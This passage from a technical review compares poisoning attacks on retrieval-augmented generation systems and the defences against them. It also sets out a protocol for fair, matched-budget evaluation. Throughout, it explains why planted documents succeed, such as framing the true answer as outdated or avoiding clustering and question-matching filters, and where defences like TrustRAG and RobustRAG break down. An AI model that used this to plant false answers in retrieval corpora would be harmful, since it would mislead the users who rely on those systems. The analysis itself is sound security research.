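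It is less clear whether the extra words increase success. When Lu and colleagues varied ToxicRAG's limit from 50 to 300 words, some of the short limits did worse and the best results came between 150 and 250. Zou and colleagues found that length made little difference to PoisonedRAG. But they tested it with five documents per target, which left almost no clean text in the context for a longer document to outweigh, so the result may not hold at N = 1.

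The difference in length probably favours ToxicRAG, by an unknown amount. Capping every attack at 30 words would leave no room for ToxicRAG's story of how the answer changed, while allowing 220 words would encourage padding in the others. An evaluator can test both limits, but neither gives a neutral comparison.

### One page, several retrievable texts

Lu and colleagues define a document as one retrievable unit. Many real systems split pages before indexing them, so one page can become several units. In one PoisonedRAG test, Zou and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles into about 21 million texts of 100 words each. An attacker who added a single 500-word page to that system would contribute five texts, enough to fill a five-document context if all of them ranked high enough. An evaluator would record this attack as N = 1 when counting pages but N = 5 when counting texts.

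Splitting can also damage an attack. One of ToxicRAG's printed examples is meant to change the date given for the start of the US animal rights movement from 1966 to 1850. It is 101 words long, and "1850" is the last word. A splitter that cut every 100 words would leave the correct date in the first text and put the false one in a text of its own. The same splitter would not divide PoisonedRAG's shorter documents.

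Neither paper measured how splitting affects an attack. Counting pages favours attackers whose material still works in pieces, and counting texts after splitting removes that advantage. Evaluators can easily equalise the number of texts after splitting, but they also need the page count to report how many edits or posts the attacker had to make.

### Computing spent before injection

An attacker can write many candidate documents and inject only the best. Writing more candidates improves the attacker's chances much as injecting more documents would, but it requires more computation rather than more injected documents. The advantage depends on the attacker having a test that predicts success in the real system.

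Lu and colleagues did not equalise how many times each attack calls the language model that writes its documents. ToxicRAG needs at least five calls per document, including one to check the result, and allows up to two revisions. PoisonedRAG needed an average of 1.6 calls per document on Natural Questions, or about eight for its native budget of five documents. One ToxicRAG document is therefore closer to PoisonedRAG's whole native budget than to a single PoisonedRAG document, in calls as well as in words.

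The number of rewriting attempts seems to matter little for these two attacks. ToxicRAG achieved most of its success without revisions, and PoisonedRAG did well with a single attempt, though again with five documents per target. In RAG Security Bench, the quality of the model writing the documents made a larger difference.

Computation matters much more when the attacker uses it to improve retrieval. Chang and colleagues searched for a good opening string by scoring up to 150,000 candidates with the retriever's embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question. Their baseline needed no search because it simply repeated the question at the start of the document. Both attacks injected one document. On ArguAna, a corpus of debate arguments, the baseline's document reached the top five for about 20% of questions, while the optimised document typically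 did so for more than 80%, with an opening of around 15 tokens. Some of the gap probably comes from the limit on the opening's length, because ArguAna's questions average 193 words and the opening could hold only a fragment of one.

This bias favours whichever attack searches more. A common limit on search would correct it, but the limit needs to be in money or computing time rather than model calls, because a call to an embedding model is far cheaper than a call to a large language model. Reporting each attack's cost is easier and may be enough when the cost is below a dollar, since few attackers would be constrained by that amount.

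### Knowing the correct answer

CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both use the correct answer in their documents, so even at equal N they rely on information that PoisonedRAG and AuthChain don't use.

Papers also differ in how reliably the attacker knows the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues obtained the correct answers by giving GPT-4o-mini the relevant texts from the corpus, even though their attacker is not supposed to be able to read it. Lu and colleagues asked a language model for the answer without any texts, both for ToxicRAG and for their version of CorruptRAG. Some of their questions are hard to answer that way, such as when the new season of *Gotham* comes out or how much a lipid panel costs. If the model's answer was wrong, the injected document would dismiss a claim that appears in no clean passage and leave the real answer unchallenged. This may have contributed to CorruptRAG's lower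 scores in the ToxicRAG comparison, although nobody has tested it.

AuthChain beat both versions of CorruptRAG on Natural Questions and HotpotQA without using the correct answer, so having the answer does not guarantee a more successful attack. Withholding the correct answer from CorruptRAG would change the attack, but an evaluator can give the same verified answer to every attack that uses one and report which attacks those are.

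### Access to the retriever

White-box access to the retriever did not consistently raise PoisonedRAG's success rate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with one document per target, the black-box version succeeded more often than the white-box version in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and language model. In Zou and colleagues' tests with five documents per target, the white-box version did better in 11 of 24 combinations, worse in 10 and the same in 3.

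White-box access could improve retrieval only a little, because the retriever already returned most black-box documents. Zou and colleagues also suspect that opening a document with the plain question, as the black-box version does, makes the model more likely to give the attacker's answer, as well as helping the document get retrieved.

Knowledge of the retriever is worth more to an attack that depends on optimisation. Chang and colleagues' attacker cannot read the embedding model's parameters but can query it, which is something between black-box and white-box access. They tested what happens when the attacker optimises against the wrong model. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, a system using OpenAI's embedding model returned the injected document for 90% of questions when the attacker had optimised against that same model. When he had used one of seven other models, the figure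 was at most 30%. (All the figures in this test are multiples of ten, which suggests that the samples were small.)

An evaluator can equalise access by comparing white-box attacks only with each other. Attacks that need to query the retriever also belong in a separate group from those that need no access, even though papers call both black-box.

### Different questions for each attack

Lu and colleagues ran each attack separately and did not fix the random seed for one of the sampling steps. They acknowledge that the attacks may have been tested on different questions as a result. The number of clean passages on Natural Questions ranged from 115 to 127 across runs, which suggests that the questions did differ.

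Drawing separate questions for each attack adds noise but doesn't favour any particular attack. ToxicRAG beat AuthChain by 88% to 83% on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, but with 100 questions per attack, the standard error of that difference is about five points, as large as the lead. ToxicRAG's biggest lead, 80% to 69% on HotpotQA, is a little under two standard errors. Using the same questions for both attacks would usually reduce the noise, because a question that is easy for one attack is often easy for the other.

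The false answers need to match as well, since a model is presumably more likely to accept a plausible one. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing one false answer per question in advance and using it for every attack.

Repeated runs of ToxicRAG suggest how much these choices can matter. Besides the 17-point gap on Natural Questions, its success with Llama-3-8B and the same retriever differed between two experiments by 10 points on HotpotQA and 6 on MS-MARCO. The retrieval figures were nearly the same in both experiments, so the number of injected documents reaching the model probably wasn't the cause. The questions or the false answers may have changed. The language model may also have changed, because Lu and colleagues used it through an online service and did not fix its version.

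An evaluator can give every attack the same questions and false answers by reusing one list, but the choice of list still affects the scores. Without any attack, the system in Zou and colleagues' default tests correctly answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. A system that already gets a question wrong is probably easier to push towards a different wrong answer, so a paper that keeps such questions may report higher attack success than one that removes them, even with the same attack and the same N.

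## How the budget decides which defence looks strong

RobustRAG and TrustRAG, two published defences for RAG systems, look about equally strong when the attacker injects one document per target, but TrustRAG looks far stronger when the attacker injects five. The table shows this for the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions. The one-document results come from *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used Mistral-Nemo-12B to answer the questions. The five-document results come from *RAG Security Bench* (Zhang and colleagues), which used GPT-4o-mini and the black-box version of the attack. Accuracy is the share of targets that the system still answered correctly.

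| Defence | N = 1: attack success | N = 1: accuracy | N = 5: attack success | N = 5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 42% | 62% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | 40% | 48% | 57% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | 10% | 69% | 58% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | 9% | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 11% | 67% | 5% | 68% |

AstuteRAG changes the most between the two budgets. It has the language model write down what it already knows about the question, merges that text with the retrieved documents, and answers from the result. A single injected document competes with the model's own text and any correct clean text. With five, the context holds 4.8 injected documents on average, and the model's own text is almost the only other text. InstructRAG, which prompts the model to explain how its answer follows from the documents and to ignore unhelpful ones, protects little at either budget.

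The language model also differs between the two budgets, so N does not explain every change in the table. When Zhou and colleagues tested RobustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B, one injected document succeeded on 27% of targets, close to the benchmark's 31% with five. The budget better explains the results for AstuteRAG. On Natural Questions, AstuteRAG cut the attack's success rate from 51% to 10% with one document, but by only 4 points with five. On HotpotQA, it cut the one-document success rate from 68% to 24% with Mistral and from 81% to 16% with Llama, but the five-document rate only from 81% to 71%.

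### Clustering when there is only one document to find

TrustRAG first clusters the retrieved documents by using K-means to sort their vectors into two groups. K-means picks two centres, assigns each document to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG then checks whether the documents in either group are unusually close together. Several documents injected for one target tend to form such a group, because one language model wrote them from the same instructions and they all resemble the same question.

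K-means always returns two groups, even when no one has attacked the system. A single injected document therefore ends up alone or grouped with clean texts, and deleting its group could remove good evidence. To avoid this, TrustRAG also measures word overlap with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Injected documents overlap heavily with one another but not with clean texts, so a mixed group scores low and TrustRAG keeps it. At N = 1, the clustering stage is meant to let the injected document through.

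Zhou and colleagues tested the clustering stage alone, using Mistral and one injected document, against three attacks on three datasets. Compared with no defence, the change in attack success ranged from a 14-point fall to an 8-point rise. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, attack success fell from 51% to 40%.

The rest of the protection comes from a second stage, which resembles AstuteRAG. The model writes a text from memory, compares it with the remaining documents, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and chooses between its own knowledge and the documents for the final answer. This stage cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 40% to 11%, partly because Mistral could already answer 70% of these questions correctly without documents, against 69% with clean retrieval. Memory doesn't explain all of the protection, since TrustRAG reached 74% accuracy under attack on HotpotQA, where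 the model answered only 57% of questions correctly without documents.

When five injected documents fill a five-document context, clustering has many documents to detect, but removing them all leaves the model with no documents to read. The benchmark's results suggest that this usually happens. Across seven attacks on Natural Questions, accuracy ranged from 1% to 33% without a defence and from 68% to 72% with TrustRAG. One would expect such a narrow range with TrustRAG if it deleted most of the context and the model answered from memory. Zhang and colleagues also checked TrustRAG's logs and found that it often removed every retrieved text, including when all of them were clean.

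TrustRAG's low attack success rate at N = 5 therefore depends on the model being able to answer the questions unaided. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a dataset about fictional events that no model could have learned in training. With no attack on the system, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Jung and colleagues varied the threshold for how close together a group of documents has to be and concluded that the default setting was not the cause.

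An attacker can also make the injected documents harder to group. The CamoDocs attack injects ten documents per target but varies them so that their vectors are not close together. TrustRAG was still the most effective of the seven defences that Jung and colleagues tried against CamoDocs. On two recent commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack's success on HotpotQA averaged 62% and 55% across defences. These averages were measured at a budget of ten, twice PoisonedRAG's native budget, so it would not be fair to compare them with results at N = 1.

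### Voting and its guarantee

RobustRAG does not try to find injected documents. It limits how much influence each one can have, in what its designers call isolate-then-aggregate:

1. The retriever returns k documents.
2. The system asks the language model the question k times, each time with only one of the documents.
3. It ranks the keywords in the k answers.
4. It builds the final answer from the highest-ranked ones.

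An injected document can change only the answer that the model gives when reading it. If r injected documents reach the context, the attacker controls at most r of the k answers. In a simplified version where each answer is one vote, the correct answer wins if

c > r

where c is the number of clean documents that lead the model to the correct answer. If every clean document does so, then c = k − r, and the condition becomes

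r < k / 2

According to Jung and colleagues, RobustRAG assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are malicious. This allows at most two malicious documents when k = 5 documents are retrieved, four when k = 10 and nine when k = 20. If all N of an attacker's documents are retrieved, the assumption holds only when k is greater than 2N. Protecting against five malicious documents would therefore require retrieving at least 11 documents and making at least 11 separate calls to the language model for each question.

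A certified budget is a number of injected documents that provably cannot change the answer. It is appealing because, within that limit, the protection does not depend on what the documents say. A CorruptRAG document and a PoisonedRAG document each count as one vote, even if the CorruptRAG document is much more persuasive when the model reads everything together.

However, c is often small. For most Natural Questions queries, only one of the top five clean texts supports the correct answer. One injected document can then tie the vote, which is below the nominal limit of two. A certificate has to hold for a particular question and its documents, and the k/2 rule gives only the best case.

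RAG Security Bench's budget exceeds what RobustRAG's guarantee covers. With k = 5, the guarantee holds only if at most two of the retrieved documents are malicious, but PoisonedRAG got an average of 4.8 into the context. RobustRAG still halved the attack's success rate, from 62% to 31%. This is useful evidence about those particular documents and that language model, but the guarantee does not cover this case, so a failure would not have refuted it.

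The benchmark's expanded datasets provide a better test of the limit, although the paper does not point this out. They add five correct texts for each target, so fewer injected documents reach the context even though the attacker still injects five. The table shows results for CorruptRAG-AK, with N = 5, k = 5 and GPT-4o-mini in every row.

| Dataset | Injected documents in the context | Success, no defence | Success, RobustRAG | Success, TrustRAG |
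|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, expanded | 1.8 | 47% | 10% | 6% |
| Natural Questions, expanded | 2.0 | 50% | 8% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO, expanded | 3.5 | 66% | 40% | 10% |
| Natural Questions | 4.8 | 88% | 26% | 4% |
| MS-MARCO | 4.8 | 96% | 55% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 5.0 | 99% | 38% | 9% |

With RobustRAG, the attack succeeded on at most 10% of targets when the average was two or below, and on 26% to 55% when it was above 2.5. RobustRAG also matched or beat TrustRAG's accuracy in the top two rows, with 75% against 61% on HotpotQA and 72% against 71% on Natural Questions, but it trailed by 24 points on the original Natural Questions.

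These are averages, and some questions in the top rows must have had three or more injected documents. The added texts also raise c, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of r. But they change both sides of the inequality in ways that should help RobustRAG while the attack's nominal budget stays the same, so the effective budget is the one that matters for a voting defence.

ReliabilityRAG also relies on agreement and should have a similar weakness, though this is a prediction from its mechanism rather than a test result. It marks which retrieved documents contradict each other and keeps a largest set without contradictions. It would usually remove a lone injected document that contradicts two or three clean texts that agree. Five injected documents with the same false answer would form the largest consistent set, and the defence would remove the clean text. Kumar and Sahaym measured a different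 problem in their version, which wrongly removed 42% of clean documents.

### Adding clean documents

An operator can also retrieve more documents, so that a fixed number of injected ones makes up a smaller share of the context. If all N injected documents are among the k retrieved, their share is N/k. Raising k from 5 to 50 therefore cuts the share of five injected documents from 100% to 10%, the same share that one injected document has at k = 10.

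The larger context helps only if the extra clean documents contain the answer. In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues raised k from 5 to 30, which lowered a single document's share of the retrieved documents from 20% to about 3%, but both versions of CorruptRAG succeeded about as often as before. They therefore tried a stronger defence, which they call correct knowledge expansion. They had GPT-4o-mini write five texts supporting the correct answer for each target, added these to the corpus, and set the system to retrieve ten documents. The attacker injected one document per target. Each cell gives the success rate without the defence, then the rate with it.

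| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG-AS | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% | 95% → 81% |
| HotpotQA | 83% → 1% | 98% → 74% | 97% → 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% → 17% | 92% → 72% | 96% → 77% |

At the same budget, a defence paper that tested only PoisonedRAG would have reported near-complete success, while one that tested only CorruptRAG would have reported a modest improvement. Five correct texts easily outweigh a document that only states a false claim. But CorruptRAG's documents describe the correct answer as outdated, and that description applies to five texts giving the answer as well as to one.

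The figures without the defence come from runs at k = 5, so the table combines the effect of the new texts with that of deeper retrieval. For CorruptRAG, the flat results between k = 5 and k = 30 suggest that depth contributed little. PoisonedRAG may have lost some of its success to depth alone. The new texts probably did more. In PoisonedRAG's own test on HotpotQA, with five injected documents at k = 50, the attack succeeded on 41% of targets. Here it had the same 10% share of the context and succeeded on 1%. (The language models differ, so part of that gap may be theirs.)

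The benchmark's version of this defence gave nearly the opposite result for CorruptRAG-AS. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 14% of targets with five injected documents per target and five added correct texts, compared with 80% when it injected one document.

The likely reason is the number of documents retrieved. The benchmark retrieved five, and the added correct texts took most of those places, leaving few for CorruptRAG-AS. The CorruptRAG tests retrieved ten, which leaves room for all five correct texts and the injected one. Adding correct texts protected the system mainly by keeping injected documents out of the context, and retrieving more documents made room for them again. An operator who used both defences together could end up less protected against this attack than with the added texts alone.

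### The arithmetic of catching documents one at a time

Many filters score each document separately. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is under a language model and removes documents that score above a threshold. A norm filter removes documents whose vectors are longer than a threshold. Such a filter applies the same test whether the attacker injects one document or ten, but its effect on the attack still varies with N. How it varies depends on what the system does when the filter flags a document.

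Suppose the filter catches each injected document with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance that it catches at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

average number that survive = N · (1 − p)

At p = 0.2, the filter catches at least one of five documents 67% of the time, but on average four get through. An operator who investigates every flagged document would usually discover the attack, while a system that silently deletes flagged documents would usually still give the false answer.

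The table estimates how often attacks succeed against a filter that catches 20% of documents. It uses the Natural Questions success rates from PoisonedRAG's controlled test, which put one to five injected documents in a five-document context. The estimates assume that every injected document would be retrieved if there were no filter, that clean texts replace deleted ones, and that the attack fails if no injected document survives. In the last column, the system withholds its answer if the filter flags even one document.

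| N | Success, no filter | At least one caught | Success if the system deletes caught documents | Success if one catch blocks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 76% | 36% | 64% | 49% |
| 3 | 84% | 49% | 77% | 43% |
| 4 | 90% | 59% | 84% | 37% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% | 91% | 33% |

The attacker should inject as many documents as possible if the system deletes documents. If it blocks answers, his best choice is two documents, and five do worse than one. Testing this filter at N = 5 would therefore make it look nearly useless in a system that deletes documents and fairly good in one that blocks answers, although the two designs are identical at N = 1.

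A better filter widens the gap. If it caught 80% of injected documents, deletion would cut the success rate of a one-document attack to 10% but leave that of a five-document attack at 40%. Blocking would stop the five-document attack almost every time, but it would also let an attacker who only wants to prevent an answer do so by planting a document the filter will flag.

Catches are rarely independent, because documents written from the same instructions share the features that filters detect. A filter may therefore catch all five or none. In that extreme case, a filter with a 20% catch rate finds the attack on 20% of targets at any N, and success at N = 5 falls from 100% to 80% under either design. The independence formula overestimates the alarm's effectiveness most when the documents resemble one another.

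### What real filters catch

Some filters catch nothing, so N is irrelevant. In the benchmark, black-box PoisonedRAG scored 62% on Natural Questions without a defence, 60% with the perplexity filter and 61% with the norm filter. Accuracy stayed at 27%. Kumar and Sahaym found that a perplexity threshold based on GPT-2, an early language model, missed all of PoisonedRAG's original documents for that dataset. The same kind of filter missed only 6% of the medical documents they generated from the attack's template. At that rate, if each document were caught independently, at least one of five would still survive for 27% of targets.

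In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether each retrieved text contains explicit instructions. With one injected document per target on Natural Questions, the filter caught 95% of prompt-injection documents, and that attack succeeded on only 6% of targets. The filter caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's documents, which contain no instructions, and those attacks still succeeded on 92% to 94% of targets.

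The reported true negative rate of 0.80 for CorruptRAG would mean that the filter flagged clean texts twice as often as injected ones, which seems unlikely. The figure may be the share of unflagged texts that were clean, rather than the share of clean texts that went unflagged. Four of the five texts in each context were clean, so a filter that flagged almost nothing would score about 0.80 on that measure. If so, the figure would drop with a larger N even if the filter did not change.

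The same reasoning applies to paraphrasing, a defence that rewords the user's question before retrieval, because an injected document may no longer match the new wording. On MS-MARCO with one document per target, paraphrasing lowered the share of PoisonedRAG documents that reached the context from 97% to 80%. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 54%, and those of the two CorruptRAG attacks fell by 17 and 18 points. In the benchmark, with five documents per target on the same dataset, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK each lost 8 points and CorruptRAG-AS gained 1.

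One would expect this pattern if injecting several documents gave the attacker several chances to be retrieved. The two evaluations don't prove this explanation, because they also differ in other settings, including the similarity measure. Zhang and colleagues judge paraphrasing ineffective in both papers. That is fair for PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG on Natural Questions, where neither attack lost more than 6 points at either budget. On MS-MARCO at N = 1, the judgement is harsher than the results justify.

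### Filters that learn the benchmark

A filter can also score well by detecting how researchers built the test documents. Black-box PoisonedRAG begins every document with the target question, while clean documents rarely contain a user's exact question. Jung and colleagues built a filter that only checks whether each retrieved document contains the question. It reduced the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and prompt injection to below 12% on every dataset and model they tested. PoisonedRAG injected ten documents per target in these tests, but the extra documents did not help because all ten contained the question.

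Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published defence evaluations to see how common this shortcut is. At least 8 used injected documents that contained the question. Another 5 had a different giveaway, such as documents longer than every clean one or a fragment of text repeated two to ten times. Repetition also makes budgets harder to compare, because a false claim that appears ten times in one document takes up far more of the context than a claim stated once, yet both count as N = 1.

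They then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own documents and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the documents for their targets, so the attacker lost little. Their rebuilt version of RAGuard, a published filter, missed 19% of the documents before the change and 76% after.

RAGuard wrongly flagged about 10% of clean documents across the four collections in the study. On an unattacked question, it would flag at least one of five clean documents about 40% of the time. With the question deleted and independent flags, the miss rates above imply that the chance of at least one flag would be about 49% for a context with one injected document and 74% for a context with five. An alarm would therefore be very weak evidence of a one-document attack, since it would go off nearly as often without one. It would be somewhat informative at N = 5.

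Twelve of the 21 published evaluations do not allow this calculation, because they do not report how often the filter flags clean documents at the threshold it uses. Some researchers summarise a filter by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random injected document as more suspicious than a random clean one. A filter with a high AUROC can still miss nearly all injected documents at its working threshold. Kumar and Sahaym changed the length of injected medical documents without adding meaningful content, and a filter of their own kept an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 99% of them. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would have reduced the misses to 32%, so most of the misses came from a threshold that no longer suited the documents.

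TrustRAG's clustering stage failed the same test, with its miss rate rising from 0% to 83%. So a method that compares documents with one another can depend on how the test set was built as much as a filter that scores each one separately does. Kumar and Sahaym do not claim a better defence. An attacker who knew how their filter worked got 98% of the injected documents past it.

### What a defence costs when N is zero

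Most questions that a system receives are presumably not targets, so their injection budget is zero. The benchmark can show how much its defences reduce accuracy at that budget, because one of its attacks, Phantom, never got a document into the context on three of the datasets under the default settings. The system therefore read only clean texts in those runs, and the table gives its accuracy.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
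|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| InstructRAG | 98% | 86% | 97% |
| AstuteRAG | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| RobustRAG | 84% | 85% | 74% |
| TrustRAG | 82% | 59% | 69% |

TrustRAG, the strongest defence at N = 5, loses the most accuracy when there is no attack. RobustRAG also loses a lot, probably because its model processes one document at a time and cannot combine facts from several. Zhou and colleagues found a similar loss for RobustRAG with Mistral, from 69% to 57% on Natural Questions and from 78% to 54% on HotpotQA. But they found that TrustRAG matched the undefended system's accuracy on clean corpora for all three datasets. Neither paper explains the disagreement. The choice of language model may matter, since a model that can answer more of the questions without retrieval loses less accuracy when the defence deletes its documents.

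If a defence lowers accuracy by a on ordinary questions and raises it by b on targeted ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the targeted share of questions exceeds

a / (a + b)

On Natural Questions, TrustRAG loses 17 points on clean contexts and gains 41 against black-box PoisonedRAG with five documents, so the share of questions under attack would have to exceed 29% for the gain to outweigh the loss. On HotpotQA, the threshold is 45%. InstructRAG gains only 12 points on Natural Questions but loses only 1, so its threshold is 8%. These thresholds are rough because the clean and targeted figures come from different sets of questions.

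A smaller budget lowers b, because an undefended system keeps more of its accuracy when only one document is injected, leaving a defence less to restore. In the tests with Mistral on Natural Questions, TrustRAG gained 25 points at N = 1. If it had also lost 17 points on clean questions, as it did in the benchmark, the threshold would have been 40% instead of 29%. Accuracy also counts a planted answer and an ordinary mistake as equally bad. The operator of a medical system might accept many more unanswered questions to avoid a few answers chosen by an attacker.

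## How to run and report a matched-budget comparison

Recent papers often match budgets, but they choose different ones. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave every attack one document and used a five-document context. *InceptionRAG* (2026) used a budget of two documents and a ten-document context, and *Divide and Doubt* (2026) used a budget of five and a five-document context. Each comparison may be fair by itself, but a reader cannot combine the three into one ranking. The protocol below avoids this problem by running every attack at a range of budgets on one system.

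### 1. Freeze the targets and the false answers

Before running any attack, the evaluator chooses one list of questions, each with a correct answer and a false one, and uses it for every attack. No attack then gets easier questions or more plausible false answers than another, and the evaluator can compare results question by question. Zhao and colleagues used the 100 targets per dataset that came with PoisonedRAG, and other researchers can use the same targets.

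In PoisonArena's contests, each attacker wants a different false answer, and one attacker could get an easier answer than another. To keep this from favoring any attacker overall, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated each contest with every possible assignment of answers to attackers (*Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*).

The evaluator also decides in advance whether to keep questions that the system gets wrong without an attack, and can easily report results both with and without them. On Natural Questions, Zhao and colleagues' own attack, MONOLOGUE, succeeded on 82% of all targets and on 79% of the 66 that the system answered correctly without an attack.

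If the system answers each question several times, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison that used different rules for two jailbreaks (methods for getting a model to comply with harmful requests). One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 tries per request and the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. For RAG attacks, averaging over repeats is safer than counting a success whenever any repeat gives the false answer.

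### 2. Fix the system and check the judge

The evaluator tests every attack with the same corpus, retriever, retrieval depth k, language model, prompt and judge, and records exact versions. Recording versions is easier for models run locally than for hosted models, which the provider can update.

Using one judge for every attack does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make more mistakes on one attack's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

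measured success = TPR · true success + FPR · (1 − true success)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, a judge that is 80% accurate on two systems gives them scores of 46% and 60%, although the true rate is 50% for both.

The judge in the ToxicRAG tests made uneven errors of this kind. Lu and colleagues compared its verdicts with the majority vote of three researchers on 100 questions per dataset. It wrongly counted 5 of 25 failures as successes on HotpotQA, but only 1 of 27 on Natural Questions. With the judge's error rates, an attack that truly succeeded half the time would score about 59% on HotpotQA and 50% on Natural Questions. These rates are rough because the counts are small. Lu and colleagues report them by dataset, but comparing attacks requires error rates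 for each attack. An evaluator can estimate these by hand-checking a sample of answers for each attack, at both low and high budgets.

### 3. Run every attack from N = 1 to at least N = k

This range covers a single injected document among clean texts and a context that the attacker can fill. Budgets above k are worth adding when an attack's documents often fail to reach the context, since extra documents can raise the chance that some do. The evaluator also includes every attack's native budget so that readers can check the new results against the original ones.

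The document sets should be nested, as they were in the LightRAG experiment. The evaluator writes the largest set once and uses its first N documents for a budget of N.

Cooperative attacks are an exception. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) generates five documents per question, each with a different rhetorical role, so the evaluator should leave the attack's cells below N = 5 empty unless its designers provide a smaller version.

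### 4. Test one target at a time, or measure the spillover

Testing targets separately keeps documents injected for one question out of the context retrieved for another. If the retriever scores each document independently, the evaluator can index everything once and hide the other targets' documents during each search. This shortcut is not exact for keyword search or for systems that build a graph from the whole corpus, because the hidden documents still affect the word statistics or the graph.

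Zhao and colleagues tested targets separately, then checked for spillover with all 100 MONOLOGUE documents in the full Natural Questions corpus. None reached the context for any of 100 unrelated questions. This is good evidence about spillover into ordinary users' questions, but for a test that attacks many targets at once, a more relevant check is to ask the target questions and count the documents in each context that were written for other targets.

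### 5. Record what reaches the context

For each target and budget, the evaluator logs the rank of every injected document in the context, the target it was written for, and whether a correct clean document is still in the context. Readers can use the log to tell whether an attack failed because its documents were missing or because the model read them and answered correctly anyway. Other researchers can also use it to recalculate the results under a different definition. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the data logged in earlier work were not detailed enough.

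### 6. Run each defence at the same budgets, on the same documents

Zhao and colleagues attacked the defended system with the same documents they had used against the undefended one, so a change in attack success could not come from differences in the documents. This tests an attacker who does not know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it might write different documents, and testing that case would need a separate run.

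The evaluator reports refusals and clean accuracy alongside attack success, because attack success alone can hide differences between defenses. The LightRAG thesis tested seven combinations of three defensive layers, and six met its preset target for reducing attacks. But every combination that included the layer that checks answers against their sources refused 69% to 80% of the attacked questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by as much as 74 points. A filter that admitted only documents from a registered list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main configuration.

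### Four summaries of a budget curve

The full budget curve is the best result to publish, but readers usually want one number. There are four common choices:

- **Success at one N** is the height of the curve at a stated budget. It suits an operator who knows roughly how many documents an attacker could add.
- **Area under the curve**, divided by the number of budgets, is the average success rate from N = 1 to some maximum. It gives every budget equal weight, as if the attacker were equally likely to have any of them.
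- **The smallest N that reaches a chosen success rate** treats documents as a price. It depends on the chosen rate, and a small error in measurement can move it by a whole document or more.
- **Success given retrieval** is the success rate among targets for which at least one of the target's own injected documents reached the context. It is closest to a measure of persuasiveness.

In an invented example, attacks A and B target the same 100 questions with k = 5. The retriever always places A's documents in the context but often misses B's, which are more convincing when they are retrieved.

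| N | A: reached the context | A: succeeded | B: reached the context | B: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 32 |
| 2 | 100 | 67 | 64 | 52 |
| 3 | 100 | 71 | 78 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 74 | 87 | 82 |
| 5 | 100 | 76 | 92 | 90 |

The summaries of these invented results disagree about which attack is stronger.

| Summary | A | B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at N = 1 | 60% | 32% | A |
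| Success at N = 5 | 76% | 90% | B |
| Average over N = 1 to 5 | 69.6% | 65.2% | A |
| Smallest N reaching 60% | 1 | 3 | A |
| Smallest N reaching 80% | Not reached | 4 | B |
| Success given retrieval, N = 1 | 60% | 80% | B |

The average also depends on the largest N it includes. If both attacks stayed at their five-document rates up to N = 8, the averages would be 72% for A and 74.5% for B, so B would lead.

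Success given retrieval is flawed in a less obvious way, because it compares the attacks on different questions. B's 80% comes from the 40 questions where its document was retrieved, and those may be unusually easy to attack. The measure can also hide part of the effect of N. In the MIRAGE study, Chen and colleagues raised the budget from one document to five at k = 5, and the reported success rate rose from 78% to 90%. If that rate covers only trials in which a document was retrieved, as it appears to, success over all trials started at about 59% and ended between 68% and 90%, depending on how much the extra documents improved retrieval. The total gain could be from 9 to 31 points.

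If a paper has room for only two numbers, the best pair is probably success at N = 1 and success at N = k. They are easy to interpret, and comparing them reveals a change in ranking like the one between A and B.

### How much a five-point gap means with 100 targets

A success rate measured on 100 targets would change somewhat with a different 100. The usual 95% confidence interval relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. The approximation fails most clearly when the rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, Zhao and colleagues found no spillover in 100 questions, for which the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. They used the Wilson interval instead, which extends up to 3.7%.

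Comparing two attacks adds the uncertainty of both rates. For ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, 88% to 83%, the standard error with two separate samples of 100 is

√(0.88 · 0.12 / 100 + 0.83 · 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.05

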